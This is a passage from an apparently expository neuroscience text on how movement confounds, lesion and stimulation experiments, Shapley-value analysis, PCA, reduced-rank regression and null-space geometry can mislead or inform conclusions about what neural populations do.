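Some neural activity looks like part of a decision because it accompanies movements the animal typically makes while deciding. A mouse may twitch its whiskers, shift its weight or lick, though the task requires none of these. Experimenters call these uninstructed movements, and until recently they seldom measured them.

Carsen Stringer and colleagues (2019) recorded more than 10,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex of mice and found that much of the activity unrelated to visual stimuli varied with facial movements. Simon Musall and colleagues (2019) imaged the cortex of mice making decisions about sights and sounds. Movements explained more of the trial-to-trial variation in neural activity than the task did, with uninstructed movements contributing most. Musall's team also found that similar average responses in different neurons could reflect very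 different mixtures of movement and task signals, which is another reason not to group neurons by their averages.

In their 2024 review, *Analysis methods for large-scale neuronal recordings*, Stringer and Pachitariu call this a stark warning to anyone studying decisions or memory. Activity that seems to reflect an internal process may be a copy of a command to the muscles or a signal from the body about its position.

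A little arithmetic shows how the mistake arises. Let c be +1 when the mouse chooses right and −1 when it chooses left, and let m be the movement of its whiskers, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a neuron responds only to the whiskers:

r = 20 + 5m

If whisker movement m and choice c have a correlation of 0.6, the neuron's average rate will be 20 + 5 × 0.6, or 23 spikes per second, on rightward choices and 17 on leftward ones, so the neuron will appear to be tuned to the choice. An experimenter who films the whiskers and fits both variables together will find a coefficient of 5 for movement and 0 for choice.

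Even with filming, no analysis could separate the two variables if the whiskers moved in exactly the same way on every rightward choice. If the decision causes the movement, researchers using a statistical model can also make the opposite mistake and attribute activity that belongs to the decision to the movement. Holding the movement constant experimentally is more convincing than subtracting its effect afterwards.

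### Whether monkeys are different

Results from mice don't necessarily hold in other species. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that in a study of macaques using the same methods as the work on mice, body movements were only minimally linked to activity in the visual cortex. Even this link almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for eye movements, which change activity in the visual cortex by shifting the image on the retina.

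The prefrontal cortex may be more like the cortex of the mouse. In another experiment, Tremblay and colleagues filmed macaques that were free to move during a cognitive task. Many of the monkeys' spontaneous movements correlated closely with events in the task but did not help the monkeys perform it, according to the Canadian Association for Neuroscience's *Brain Star Award winner Sébastien Tremblay*. The association gives the example of tilting one's head while choosing between two cereals, and suggests that supposed signals of cognition may only be artefacts of such movements.

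That claim goes further than the experiment supports. The published paper reports that uninstructed movements explained about as much of the variation in the neurons' activity as the task did, but that restraining the monkeys' heads had no measurable effect on the neurons' responses. If the task signals were movement signals, restraint should have reduced them. Unmeasured movement is therefore a serious confound in monkeys, but it probably doesn't account for the tuning that Tremblay's team found in the three tasks that monkeys can still perform after lesions of area 8A.

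### Task signals across the whole brain

In 2025 the International Brain Laboratory, whose recordings Posani and colleagues had searched for clusters, published a map of activity in hundreds of regions of the mouse brain during the lab's wheel-turning task. Signals about the visual stimulus were relatively confined, appearing briefly in the classical visual areas and then in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain that also carried information about the choice. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere, and responses to the reward were also widespread.

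A mouse is unlikely to need nearly its whole brain to turn a wheel. Large recordings find task-related activity that widely partly because they can detect very weak signals. If a neuron's average firing rate differs between left and right choices by a tenth of the standard deviation of its noise, a decoder using that neuron alone will be right 52% of the time. If the neurons' noise is independent, the separation between the two choices grows with the square root of the number of neurons, so a decoder will be right about 69% of the time with 100 such neurons and about 94% with 1,000. A weak signal that spreads into an area from elsewhere can therefore be easy to decode.

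Noise that neurons share slows this growth and can stop it. But Stringer and Pachitariu report that in many analyses, the amount of information keeps rising beyond 10,000 neurons. They add that it is not yet known whether such information-rich activity is also "rich with meaning". As recordings grow, experimenters will decode more task variables in more brain areas, and each success will be weaker evidence that the area uses the decoded variable.

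### What the extra signals might be for

Activity that a task can do without may still be useful for something that the experiment didn't test. Learning is perhaps the likeliest candidate. Some neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex signal the direction of an eye movement after the eye has already moved, when they can no longer influence it. The brain could use a record of this kind to link an action to its result. In a simple learning rule, the connection from a sensory neuron to a group of neurons that drives the response changes after each trial by

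Δw = η × (reward − expected reward) × x × c

where η sets the speed of learning, x is the sensory neuron's activity and c is a signal of the choice just made. Silencing the neurons that carry c makes every change 0. The existing connections stay as they are, so a well-trained animal performs as well as ever and the experimenter concludes that the signal is unnecessary. If the experimenter now reverses which response earns the reward, an intact animal will learn the new rule and the silenced one will not.

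Copies of movement commands may help the brain monitor the effects of its own actions. When an animal turns its head, the image of the scene moves across its retina, and a brain area that receives a signal about the turn can distinguish this from motion in the world. A task with a fixed head and a stationary picture would not require that ability.

An animal may also keep signals active because other tasks need them. Tremblay's monkeys had learned four tasks, one of which depended on the recorded area. Representing the relevant variables all the time might be more efficient than switching the representation on and off, particularly if the animal can't predict what it will have to do next. If so, the activity would depend on the animal's training, and monkeys trained only on the three tasks that survive the lesion should show weaker tuning in area 8A.

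Some of the activity may have no use at all. Cortical areas have many connections with one another, and neither learning nor evolution is likely to remove a signal that does no harm where it arrives. Even if a signal would be useful for learning or monitoring, the animal may not use it that way.

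## What silencing and stimulating units can establish

Experimenters usually describe the results of silencing or stimulating a unit in terms of necessity and sufficiency. A unit is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour can't occur without the unit's activity, and sufficient if that activity is enough to produce the behaviour. Experimenters call a unit necessary when silencing it abolishes the behaviour, and sufficient when stimulating it evokes the behaviour.

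Silencing or stimulating a unit establishes less than those terms suggest, because both can affect other units. When a unit falls silent, the rest of the brain may adapt or stop working properly for a while. When an experimenter stimulates a unit, many other units can respond, and the behaviour may depend on them.

### How wiring can mislead both tests

Parker (2022), in *Neurobiological reduction*, uses circuits of a few units to illustrate the problem. If unit x₁ is the only input to an output neuron y, silencing x₁ stops y and stimulating x₁ activates it, so x₁ passes the tests for both necessity and sufficiency. If a second unit, x₂, can drive y when x₁ is silent, silencing x₁ no longer stops y, and the experimenter concludes that x₁ is sufficient but unnecessary. Such a circuit is redundant, meaning that several units or pathways can each do the same job. (Biologists call this degeneracy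 when the parts differ in structure.) The experimenter's conclusion is correct, but x₁ may still be the unit that always drives y under normal conditions.

A chain can make a unit appear to have more influence than it does. Let x₁ excite x₂, x₂ excite x₃ and x₃ excite x₄, and let all four excite y, which fires only if it receives all four inputs. Stimulating x₁ activates y, and silencing x₁ prevents this, so x₁ again appears necessary and sufficient. Yet x₁ supplies only one of the four inputs that y needs. If the experimenter stimulates x₁ while silencing x₂, y does not fire.

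Feedback can even make it hard to tell whether a unit excites or inhibits another. Parker simulated a circuit in which x₁ excites both an output neuron, y₁, and an inhibitory neuron, x₂, which inhibits y₁. Stimulating x₂ lowers y₁'s activity, and removing x₂ raises it. When Parker added a connection through which y₁ excites x₁, removing x₂ still raised y₁'s activity, but stimulating x₂ made y₁ oscillate. The extra inhibition lowers y₁'s activity, so y₁ excites x₁ less, and x₁ excites x₂ less. With less inhibition from x₂, y₁ recovers and excites x₁ again, which raises x₂'s activity and restarts the cycle. An experimenter watching y₁ would see its activity rise as well as fall, even though the connection from x₂ to y₁ is always inhibitory.

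In the same simulation, x₁ also drives a neuron y₂ that has no role in the behaviour and no connection with x₂. If y₁ inhibits x₁ instead of exciting it, removing x₂ makes x₁ oscillate, and y₂ oscillates with it. Neurologists call such remote effects of a local injury diaschisis.

Two effects can also cancel. Parker describes a version in which x₂ inhibits both y₁ and y₂, while y₂ inhibits y₁. With simple numbers,

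y₂ = 10 − x₂

y₁ = 20 − x₂ − y₂

If x₂ is 4, then y₂ is 6 and y₁ is 10. Silencing x₂ raises y₂ to 10 but leaves y₁ at 10. Changing x₂ alone never alters y₁, so the experimenter would probably conclude that x₂ is not an input to y₁. Holding y₂ at 6 while silencing x₂ would reveal the mistake, because y₁ would then rise to 14.

### Skills that survive a lesion but not sudden silencing

Parker chose these circuits to produce this problem, so they don't show how often it occurs in real experiments. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) found two cases in animals where silencing a brain area gave a misleading answer (*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*).

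Otchy and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Each rat developed its own precise sequence of paw movements. Earlier work had shown that rats keep this skill after losing their motor cortex, but when the team injected five trained rats with muscimol, the drug that Jeurissen's team used in monkeys, the rats performed far worse. The team later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats. Ten days later, with no practice in between, it pressed the lever as well as before. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* reports that the comparison began by accident, when Bence Ölveczky, who led the research, damaged a rat's motor cortex while injecting the drug.

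Otchy and colleagues also used light to stimulate the motor cortex, too weakly to move a resting rat, and this disrupted the sequence just as much.

They looked for an explanation in zebra finches, because physiologists know much more about the circuit for song. An area called Nif excites another called HVC, which is essential for song and probably sets its timing. Within about 20 minutes of a muscimol injection into Nif, the birds were producing variable, unstructured sounds like those of birds without an HVC. When the team destroyed Nif instead, the birds resumed singing two days later, and their songs were close to normal. The drug probably hadn't leaked into HVC, since the same dose injected above Nif, nearer to HVC, had no effect.

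The team then recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on the same side of the brain. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif, activity in HVC fell sharply and some of the first songs were badly degraded. The song returned to normal by the second day, and the pattern of activity in HVC returned to normal by the third.

We would expect this if HVC neurons adjust to the loss of a steady input. Suppose a neuron fires when its input reaches 10, and it receives 8 from the previous neuron in a chain and 3 from Nif. Without Nif it receives only 8, so it stays silent and the song stops there. If the neuron gradually lowers its threshold to 8, the chain works again, although Nif has not recovered and the bird has learned nothing. Simulations by Otchy and colleagues produced this kind of recovery, but they don't rule out other mechanisms.

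They call a circuit permissive if a behaviour depends on its activity in the short term but the circuit supplies no essential information. An instructive circuit supplies information or a computation that is not available elsewhere. On this evidence, the motor cortex and Nif are permissive for performing these skills. Both may still be instructive for learning the skills, since rats can't learn the lever sequence without a motor cortex.

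A permanent lesion can therefore fail to reveal a real contribution if the brain compensates, as it did after the inactivation of LIP, and sudden silencing can suggest a contribution that doesn't exist. The animal's recovery doesn't show which has happened, because both compensation and the readjustment of a downstream area lead to recovery. Recovery time also varies widely. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023) silenced some of the inhibitory neurons in a song circuit of zebra finches, and the song took about two months to recover.

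### Telling a source of information from a source of support

Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, devised a test that combines brief and sustained silencing in the same mice. The mice learned to lick when they saw a faint pattern. For six daily sessions, the team used light to silence V1 on a third of the trials, and the mice became much worse at detecting the pattern on those trials. The team then kept the light on throughout each session for six days. The mice had largely recovered by the first full day of sustained silencing. When the team went back to silencing V1 on a third of the trials, the deficit returned on the first day.

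If V1 were only permissive, whatever area it supports should have adjusted to V1's absence by the end of the second stage, and brief silencing should no longer have mattered. Quintana and colleagues conclude that V1 is the mouse's default source of information for this task and that other circuits can stand in for it. The supported area does not seem to have readjusted as soon as V1 came back, because V1 was also active overnight between the sessions of sustained silencing, and the mice did not start those sessions badly.

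In separate recordings, however, the light reduced firing in V1 by only about 76% over 40 minutes, so the mice may have recovered partly by making better use of the remaining activity. After surgical removal of V1, mice recovered only partially over a week, but the surgery also led to a loss of neurons in the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes, which may explain some of the lasting deficit.

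Stimulation raises a similar question about what an area normally does. A clear case comes from mice reaching for food.

*Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* reports that silencing a mouse's motor cortex partway through a reach froze the limb in midair, while routine movements continued normally. The freezing alone could be another off-target effect. But when the experimenters silenced the cortex of a resting mouse and then ended the silencing, the mouse sometimes performed the whole grabbing movement with no food present. A circuit that only supplied background excitation would be unlikely to produce this movement. Even so, the cortex might trigger a sequence that other areas store, as x₁ triggers its chain.

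Ölveczky told Scientific American that such techniques may show that a circuit can perform a function without showing that it normally does. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* adds that a perturbation may force the brain into a state that never occurs naturally, and recommends caution about claims of necessity or sufficiency based on a single area.

### Sharing the credit among redundant units

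Silencing units one at a time can miss redundant units, even if the method affects only its target. Suppose a behaviour occurs if unit C is active and at least one of units A and B is active. Silencing only A or only B changes nothing, so an experimenter who tested one unit at a time would conclude that only C matters, even though silencing A and B together abolishes the behaviour. No unit is sufficient alone, but A will appear to be if the experimenter stimulates it while C happens to be active.

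The control of rapid eye movements has roughly this structure. The frontal eye field, in the cortex, and the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, both connect directly to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes. *Methods matter* reports that stimulating either evokes an eye movement. Destroying one causes only a temporary deficit, but destroying both causes a lasting one.

A is what philosophers call an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient set. A and C together are sufficient for the behaviour, but they aren't necessary, because B and C together would also produce it. A is a necessary part of the pair A and C but is insufficient on its own. *Lost in translation* argues that most causes in complex systems are of this kind, so an adequate explanation has to describe many such factors and how they interact.

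The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture, gives each unit a number. Start with every unit silent, restore the units one at a time, and note how much each adds to the outcome when it returns. A unit's Shapley value is its average added contribution over all possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of units, the sum runs over all n! orders, S is the set of units restored before unit i, and v is the outcome with a given set active. In the example, v is 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Three units have six orders:

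| Order of restoring | Unit that completes the behaviour |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| B, A, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

C therefore has a value of 4/6, or 2/3, and A and B have 1/6 each. The values add up to 1, which is the outcome with all three units active. A unit that never adds anything has a value of 0.

The same calculation works for the earlier circuit, in which the choice depended on the difference between units 1 and 2. Its accuracy is 50% with both silent or with only unit 2 active, 69% with only unit 1 active, and 100% with both active. Averaged over the two orders of adding the units, unit 1 adds 34.5 percentage points and the untuned unit 2 adds 15.5. Silencing the units one at a time gave losses of 50 and 31 points, which total 81, more than the 50 points lost when both are silent.

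Calculating the values exactly requires testing every combination of units, and n units have 2ⁿ combinations. That is about a million for 20 units and 69 billion for 36. Researchers therefore estimate the values from a random sample of orders. With 1,000 orders, the estimate for A in the example would typically be off by about 0.01.

### Lesioning combinations in a network that plays a game

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single lesions with combinations of lesions in a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections. The network played *Space Invaders*, and an evolutionary algorithm had shaped its wiring. It played poorly, though better than chance, averaging 337 points compared with 148 for random moves and about 1,650 for a person.

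Removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections made little difference. Yet cutting one of those connections, a loop from neuron 0 back to itself, did more damage than cutting any other. Neuron 0 makes the player do nothing. An input neuron, labelled −4, excites it, and the loop inhibits it. Without the loop, neuron 0 overrides the neurons for other actions and the player stands still. Cutting the connection from neuron −4 as well restores the score. Physiologists have seen such paradoxical effects in cats and people, where a second lesion reverses the harm of the first.

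Fakhar and Hilgetag then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders. Neuron 0 now ranked first among the neurons, and most of its value came from the loop. Cutting the connection from neuron −4 alone had no effect, but the connection had a large negative value because it does harm whenever the loop is missing.

They conclude that single lesions had missed the most important neuron, but this depends on what "important" means. A unit is equally likely to come at any position in the order, so the case in which the other 18 neurons are all intact makes up only 1/19 (about 5%) of the average. Since the intact network can do without neuron 0, the neuron's high value must come from networks that have already lost other neurons. That value is useful for predicting the effects of further damage. Single lesions may be better for learning what the intact network relies on, although they also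 give A and B no credit in the example with C.

Their analysis of pairs is more informative. They take the value of two units treated as one, then subtract the value that each has when the other is silent:

interaction = φ(i and j together) − φ(i with j silent) − φ(j with i silent)

For A and B, this is 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2, or −1/2, and the negative sign indicates redundancy. For A and C, it is 1 − 0 − 1/2, or +1/2, because A contributes nothing without C. In the game-playing network, the loop and the connection from neuron −4 had the strongest positive interaction. This led Fakhar and Hilgetag to find the rivalry that explains the paradoxical effect.

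### Activity and contribution over time

A single number per unit can't show when that unit contributes. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) calculated a Shapley value at each moment, so they could compare a unit's contribution directly with its activity.

They first fed 30 sine waves of different sizes and frequencies into one artificial neuron. When the neuron only added the waves, each wave's contribution was identical to the wave itself, and when it also doubled the total, every contribution doubled. In both cases, a recording of the input would show the exact shape of its contribution.

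They then passed the total through tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, which distorted the contributions. Suppose one input is 1 and the other is −1. Adding the first raises the output by 0.76, whether it is added before or after the other. If the other input is 2, the first still adds 0.76 when it is added before, but only 0.03 when it is added after, because the output is already near its limit. Its average contribution falls to 0.40 although its own activity hasn't changed, so a recording of that input alone could not reveal the difference.

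The next test used an echo state network of 36 units that learned to continue a chaotic signal. In this type of network, the internal connections are random and fixed, and training changes only the weights of the final readout. One unit was nearly silent, with activity that stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, yet it contributed strongly to the output. Across the network, the correlation between a unit's activity and its contribution ranged from positive to negative. Units with very similar activity made quite different contributions.

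A large weight can explain why the nearly silent unit matters. In a weighted sum, an activity of 0.005 with a weight of 100 counts for as much as an activity of 0.5 with a weight of 1. Fakhar and colleagues found this pattern when they compared units by readout weight. The unit with the largest weight varied little but contributed a lot, while the unit with the smallest weight varied a lot but contributed little. The differences between units with similar activity are stronger evidence, because rescaling cannot turn a positive correlation into a negative one without reversing the sign of the weight.

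### What a Shapley value depends on

A Shapley value is a share of a specific outcome. Suppose the experimenter measures the strength of the behaviour in the example with A, B and C, and finds that it is 1 with C and either of the others, but 2 with all three. The values become 1 for C and 1/2 each for A and B. C's share has dropped from two-thirds to a half, although the circuit is the same. Fakhar and colleagues likewise distinguish a unit's contribution to a network's output from its contribution to a performance score, and regard the two as complementary.

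The method of silencing matters as much. Nif would receive a substantial value if an experimenter silenced it with a drug and tested the bird at once, but a value near zero if the test came days after a lesion. Fakhar and colleagues retrained the readout after every lesion, so their values exclude any contribution the remaining units could replace, though they report that the mismatch with activity does not depend on retraining. In an animal, the extent of the silencing also matters. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* points out that silencing tissue beyond the target can exaggerate the target's role, while sparing part of the target can make it seem less important than it is.

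The value also does not describe a mechanism. C would score 2/3 whether it carried a detailed command that A or B merely released, or supplied steady excitation while A and B each carried the command. Fakhar and Hilgetag say that the value does not show what computation a unit performs, and they found out what neuron 0 was doing by tracing its connections.

Nobody can silence thousands of combinations of areas in a living brain. Fakhar and Hilgetag suggest doing it in a model and then testing the most informative predictions in animals. This works only if the model responds to silencing as the brain does, and a model that matches the brain's recorded activity may not. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* tested this by building models of simulated circuits whose wiring was known and silencing one area in each. In one reference circuit, silencing the area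 lowered the rate of successful trials by 3%. A conventional model predicted that every trial would succeed, while models with more biological constraints came much closer to the circuit's actual success rate.

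## Populations defined by patterns of joint activity

Silencing experiments link a function to specific cells, even when they silence cells in combination. Many neuroscientists now look instead for functions in patterns of joint activity. On this view, a functional population is a direction in activity space, or a subspace spanned by several directions, and the same cells can take part in many patterns at once.

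This approach suits cells with mixed selectivity because it does not require assigning each cell to a group. However, a pattern can dominate a recording without affecting the behaviour, so researchers still have to find out which patterns are relevant.

### Two cells and one output

Let r₁ and r₂ be the firing rates of two cells, measured from their usual levels, and suppose that

output = r₁ + r₂

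If the first cell's rate rises by 1 and the second's falls by 1, written (+1, −1), the output doesn't change. If both rise by 1, written (+1, +1), the output rises by 2. Neuroscientists call (+1, −1) an output-null direction and (+1, +1) an output-potent one. Each cell's rate changes by 1 in both directions, so neither cell is null or potent on its own.

Suppose that activity varies independently along the two directions, with a standard deviation of 10 along the null direction and 1 along the potent one. Each cell then has a standard deviation of about 7.1 and a correlation of 0.1 with the output. An experimenter could account for 1% of the output's variance by recording one cell, and all of it by recording both. Silencing either cell would raise the standard deviation of the output from 1.4 to 7.1, because the silenced cell would no longer cancel the other's fluctuations.

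An experimenter who sorted cells by similarity would also separate these two, since their activity has a correlation of −0.98. In *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease*, Mitchell-Heggs, Prado and colleagues (2022) warn that the common practice of grouping neurons with highly correlated activity can lead researchers to conclude that a group does not encode a variable when its members encode it collectively.

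### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis, or PCA, is the most common way to find patterns of joint activity. It reduces the number of dimensions needed to describe a recording, as follows:

1. Put the recording in a table X, with one row for each of T moments and one column for each cell, and subtract each cell's average.
2. Calculate the covariance of every pair of cells, C = XᵀX / T.
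3. Find the direction along which activity varies most. This is the vector v with the largest λ in the equation Cv = λv, and λ is the variance along it.
4. Find the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and continue in the same way.
5. Keep the first few directions, and describe each moment by its position along them.

In the example, each cell has a variance of 50.5 and their covariance is −49.5. Multiplying the covariance matrix C by (1, −1) gives 100 × (1, −1), and multiplying it by (1, 1) gives 1 × (1, 1). The variances along these two directions are therefore 100 and 1, and the first component accounts for 100/101, or about 99%, of the total. An experimenter who kept only this component would summarize the recording very well but lose (1, 1), the only direction that affects the output.

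The calculation does not use the output, so it can't pick out directions by their relevance to it. Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues point out that the variance of a cortical neuron's spike count grows with its mean, so the leading components may mostly describe the most active neurons. Experimenters often average over trials first to reduce this effect, but averaging also removes any coordination between cells that differs from trial to trial.

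### Including the output in the analysis

Reduced-rank regression looks for the directions that best predict something else. In neuroscience this is usually the activity of a second brain area, but it could equally be the activity of muscles. Wu and Pillow (2025), in *Reduced rank regression for neural communication*, explain the method for neuroscientists. Let X be the activity of the input cells and Y the outputs. The model is

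Y = XW + noise, with W = UVᵀ

where W holds a weight from each input cell to each output. U and V have only r columns each, so everything that passes from input to output must go through r patterns. Fitting the model takes three steps:

1. Find the weights that predict Y from X with the smallest squared error, ignoring the limit on the number of patterns.
2. Apply PCA to the predicted outputs, and keep the first r components.
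3. Keep only the part of the weights that contributes to those components.

Suppose the two cells drive two muscles, with y₁ = r₁ + r₂ and y₂ = 2(r₁ + r₂). The first step gives each cell a weight of 1 on the first muscle and 2 on the second. The predicted outputs are always in the ratio 1 to 2, so a single component describes them fully. The input pattern that drives this component is (1, 1), the potent direction that PCA would have ranked last. Activity in the input area along (1, −1) has no effect on either muscle.

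A common shortcut is to reduce the inputs with PCA and then predict the outputs from the leading components. If only the first component were kept, this would show no relation between the cells and the muscles.

Reduced-rank regression finds the directions that explained most of the output during the recording, which may not be the ones with the strongest weights. Suppose one input has a standard deviation of 10 and a weight of 1 on the first muscle, and another has a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 3 on the second. The first input moves its muscle by about 10 and the second by about 3. If r is 1, reduced-rank regression keeps the first input, while the best one-pattern summary of the weights alone would keep the second. The method can therefore miss a direction with a strong effect that the animal happened not to use.

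Wu and Pillow also stress that the method is correlational. If a third area drives both the inputs and the outputs, the regression will find a pattern that predicts the outputs well, even though changing that pattern would not affect them.

### Preparing a movement without making it

In 2014 Matthew Kaufman and colleagues used null directions to explain the old puzzle of how motor cortex can prepare a movement without causing it. While a monkey that has seen a target waits for a signal to reach for it, neurons in its motor and premotor cortex change their firing. The primary motor cortex sends axons to the spinal cord, yet the arm stays still. The standard explanation was that preparatory activity is a weak version of the activity during movement, too weak to drive the muscles.

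Kaufman's team proposed that the preparatory changes cancel out in the muscles' readout, as r₁ and r₂ do. There are far more neurons than muscles, so null directions almost certainly exist, but the brain might not use them. The team fitted a linear relation between neural and muscle activity during the reach and applied it to neural activity from the waiting period. Most of the preparatory activity lay in directions that the fitted relation mapped to zero. They found evidence of the same arrangement between premotor cortex and primary motor cortex, which would explain why preparatory activity is weaker in the second area.

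Lebedev (2017), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, objects that the fitted weights need not correspond to real connections, because neurons and muscles may be correlated through a shared input. He would not be surprised if a relation fitted to one period of a task produced no meaningful output in another, since decoders for brain-controlled devices often fail when the task changes. He does find it surprising that so much activity lay in the null directions.

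Lebedev also points to a conflict with older work. Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues gave each neuron an arrow in its preferred direction of movement, scaled the arrow by the neuron's firing, and added the arrows up. This is also a weighted sum of firing rates, but during the waiting period the total already pointed towards the coming movement. Some preparatory activity must therefore have been potent by this measure, though Lebedev says it isn't clear how much. Kaufman's monkeys had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen while they waited, but those in the older experiments did not. Gaze direction affects firing in both areas, so it could have distorted either result. Lebedev suggests making the monkeys hold their gaze throughout, including during the reach.

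Eye movements provide a more direct challenge. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, studied part of the frontal eye fields that helps to control smooth pursuit. Preparatory firing there predicted the movement that followed, which they count as evidence against the null-space explanation. They propose that the area sets a gain:

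eye velocity command = gain × motion of the target

While the target is stationary, the command is zero at any gain, so the area can prepare without cancelling anything. The pattern of activity was also partly reorganised between preparation and movement. The two mechanisms could coexist, and the arm may use one of them more than the eye does.

"Null" is easily misread as "irrelevant". Preparation would be pointless if it never affected the movement. Write o for the sum r₁ + r₂ and d for the difference r₁ − r₂, and suppose that the circuit updates the sum by

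o(next) = 0.5 × o + 0.5 × g × d

where g is 0 during the wait and becomes 1 at the signal to move. With d at 4 and o at 0, the output stays at 0 during the wait and then jumps to 2. The difference between the cells has no immediate effect on the output but determines the size of the later movement. An experimenter who removed the difference just before the signal would abolish the movement.

Preventing preparatory activity from causing movement is a separate control problem. In the model from *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, preparatory activity briefly leaves the null space and makes the hand drift, unless the model also penalises premature movement. With that penalty, the model can prepare quickly within the null space, but only by using feedback to correct its activity.

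Researchers also use these terms where the link to muscles is much less direct. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* applies the distinction to each recorded brain region in mice that lick for a reward. A region's movement dimensions are those in which its activity best matches activity in the brainstem nuclei that drive licking, and its movement-null dimensions are at right angles to them. Even a region with no influence over the tongue would have a best match, so "movement dimension" here refers to similarity to brainstem activity, not control of movement.

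### A narrow channel between two visual areas

The same geometry can describe how one part of the cortex affects another. In *Cortical Areas Interact through a Communication Subspace*, Semedo, Zandvakili and colleagues (2019) recorded simultaneously from V1 and V2, the next visual area, in anaesthetised macaques. They used the variation in neurons' responses to repeated presentations of the same image to examine how much of V1's activity is reflected in V2.

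Semedo and colleagues divided the V1 cells into a source group and a target group, then used reduced-rank regression to predict both V2 and the target group from the source. About two patterns of source activity predicted V2 as well as an unrestricted regression did, while predicting the V1 target group took three or four. V2's own activity had more dimensions than the target group's, so the difference wasn't due to simpler activity in V2. The difference also remained when they matched the two targets for how much their receptive fields overlapped with those of the source. They call the small set of V1 patterns that predict V2 activity a communication subspace.

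The patterns that predicted V2 activity were not the largest shared fluctuations in V1, so PCA on V1 alone would have identified the wrong patterns. Here, real data show a milder version of the two-cell example. Simons Foundation's *Brain Areas May Use “Subspace” Communication to Talk to One Another* (2019) adds that no particular subset of V1 neurons drives V2. Byron Yu, one of the study's leaders, explains in the article that a subspace can exist whether or not every V1 neuron projects to V2, because it depends on how the connection weights are arranged. If all V2 cells weight V1's activity in similar ways, changes in V1 that cancel under those weights will not affect V2.

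This could let V1 send different information to different areas. One area might respond to the patterns that carry colour and another to those that carry motion, even if the same V1 cells take part in both. Adam Kohn, another leader of the study, suggests that an animal could strengthen a connection between areas by producing more of the patterns the receiving area responds to, which would be faster than changing synapses.

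The evidence for this is much weaker than for the geometry. The recordings came from animals that were not doing a task, and the analysis used fluctuations, which may not carry the information that V2 uses from V1. The unrestricted regression predicted only about 15% of the variation in V2, so the analysis may have missed many other patterns. The number of patterns also rose with the amount of data. With 100 trials, the analysis found about one pattern for each target, and the difference between V2 and V1 disappeared. The count of two therefore includes only the patterns that could be detected with 400 trials. The Simons Foundation overstates the contrast when it reports that cells within V1 share all their information.

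A model in *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* reproduces both the small number of patterns between V1 and V2 and the larger number within V1. This shows that a plausible circuit can produce the result, but not that patterns outside the subspace fail to affect V2. An experimenter would have to produce those patterns in V1 to test this.

### From a pattern to a cell in the leech

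The leech experiment described earlier did lead from an analysis of joint activity to a successful intervention. In that 2005 study, Kevin Briggman, Henry Abarbanel and William Kristan gave the nervous system the same stimulus each time, and its response varied between swimming and crawling. They filmed the neurons with dyes that respond to voltage. After reducing the recordings with PCA, they used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction w that best separates two outcomes relative to the variation within each:

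separation = (difference between the averages along w)² / (variance along w)

Combining cells' firing rates can detect a decision that no single cell reveals. Suppose that, in the earlier two-cell example, the first cell's average rate is 3 higher before swimming than before crawling, and the second cell's is 1 higher. Each difference is less than half of that cell's standard deviation. But the sum of the rates differs by 4 and has a standard deviation of 1.4, so it separates the outcomes by 2.8 standard deviations.

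The team stimulated cell 208, which contributed strongly to the direction they found in the leech. Injecting current to raise the cell's voltage made the system crawl more often or delayed swimming, while lowering its voltage favoured swimming. These effects indicate that the cell influences the choice between the two behaviours rather than only reflecting it.

The cell's contribution to the direction would not have been enough to show that the cell was relevant, because a cell can receive a large weight for helping the experimenter cancel noise, as unit 2 did in the three-unit circuit, which the animal may not do. Changing one cell's voltage also moves activity along every direction the cell contributes to, so the experiment confirmed that the cell was relevant but not that the leech uses the direction found by the analysis.

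The leech appeared to use many of the same cells for different behaviours. Briggman and Kristan later found 90 cells in one ganglion that oscillated during swimming, and 84 of them were among the 188 that oscillated during crawling. Knowing only that these shared cells were active would not show which behaviour they were producing, though the order in which they fired might.

### Perturbing a chosen pattern

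A direct test of a pattern would change that pattern and no others. In the two-cell example, raising both rates by 3 should raise the output by 6, and raising one by 3 while lowering the other by 3 should leave the output unchanged. Both interventions change each cell's rate by the same amount, so if only the first affects the output, the difference must be due to the direction of the change and not its size. Stimulating a single cell would move activity equally along both directions, so it could not show which one matters.

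In targeted optical stimulation, experimenters make neurons produce a light-sensitive channel, then shape a laser beam into many small spots, each aimed at a chosen cell, while filming the activity of the surrounding cells. Luis Carrillo-Reid and colleagues (2019) used this method in the visual cortex of mice that had learned to respond to a pattern of stripes. They looked for cells that tended to activate a group associated with the stripes. Stimulating two of these cells improved the mice's performance when the stripes were faint, while stimulating unselective cells made it worse.

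The experiment shows that which cells are activated matters, as well as how many. It is weaker evidence about directions, because the group consisted of cells that fired together, and a physiologist could also have described them as a set of labelled cells. This kind of stimulation can only raise firing, but to produce (+1, −1) from the usual level, an experimenter would need to excite one cell while inhibiting the other.

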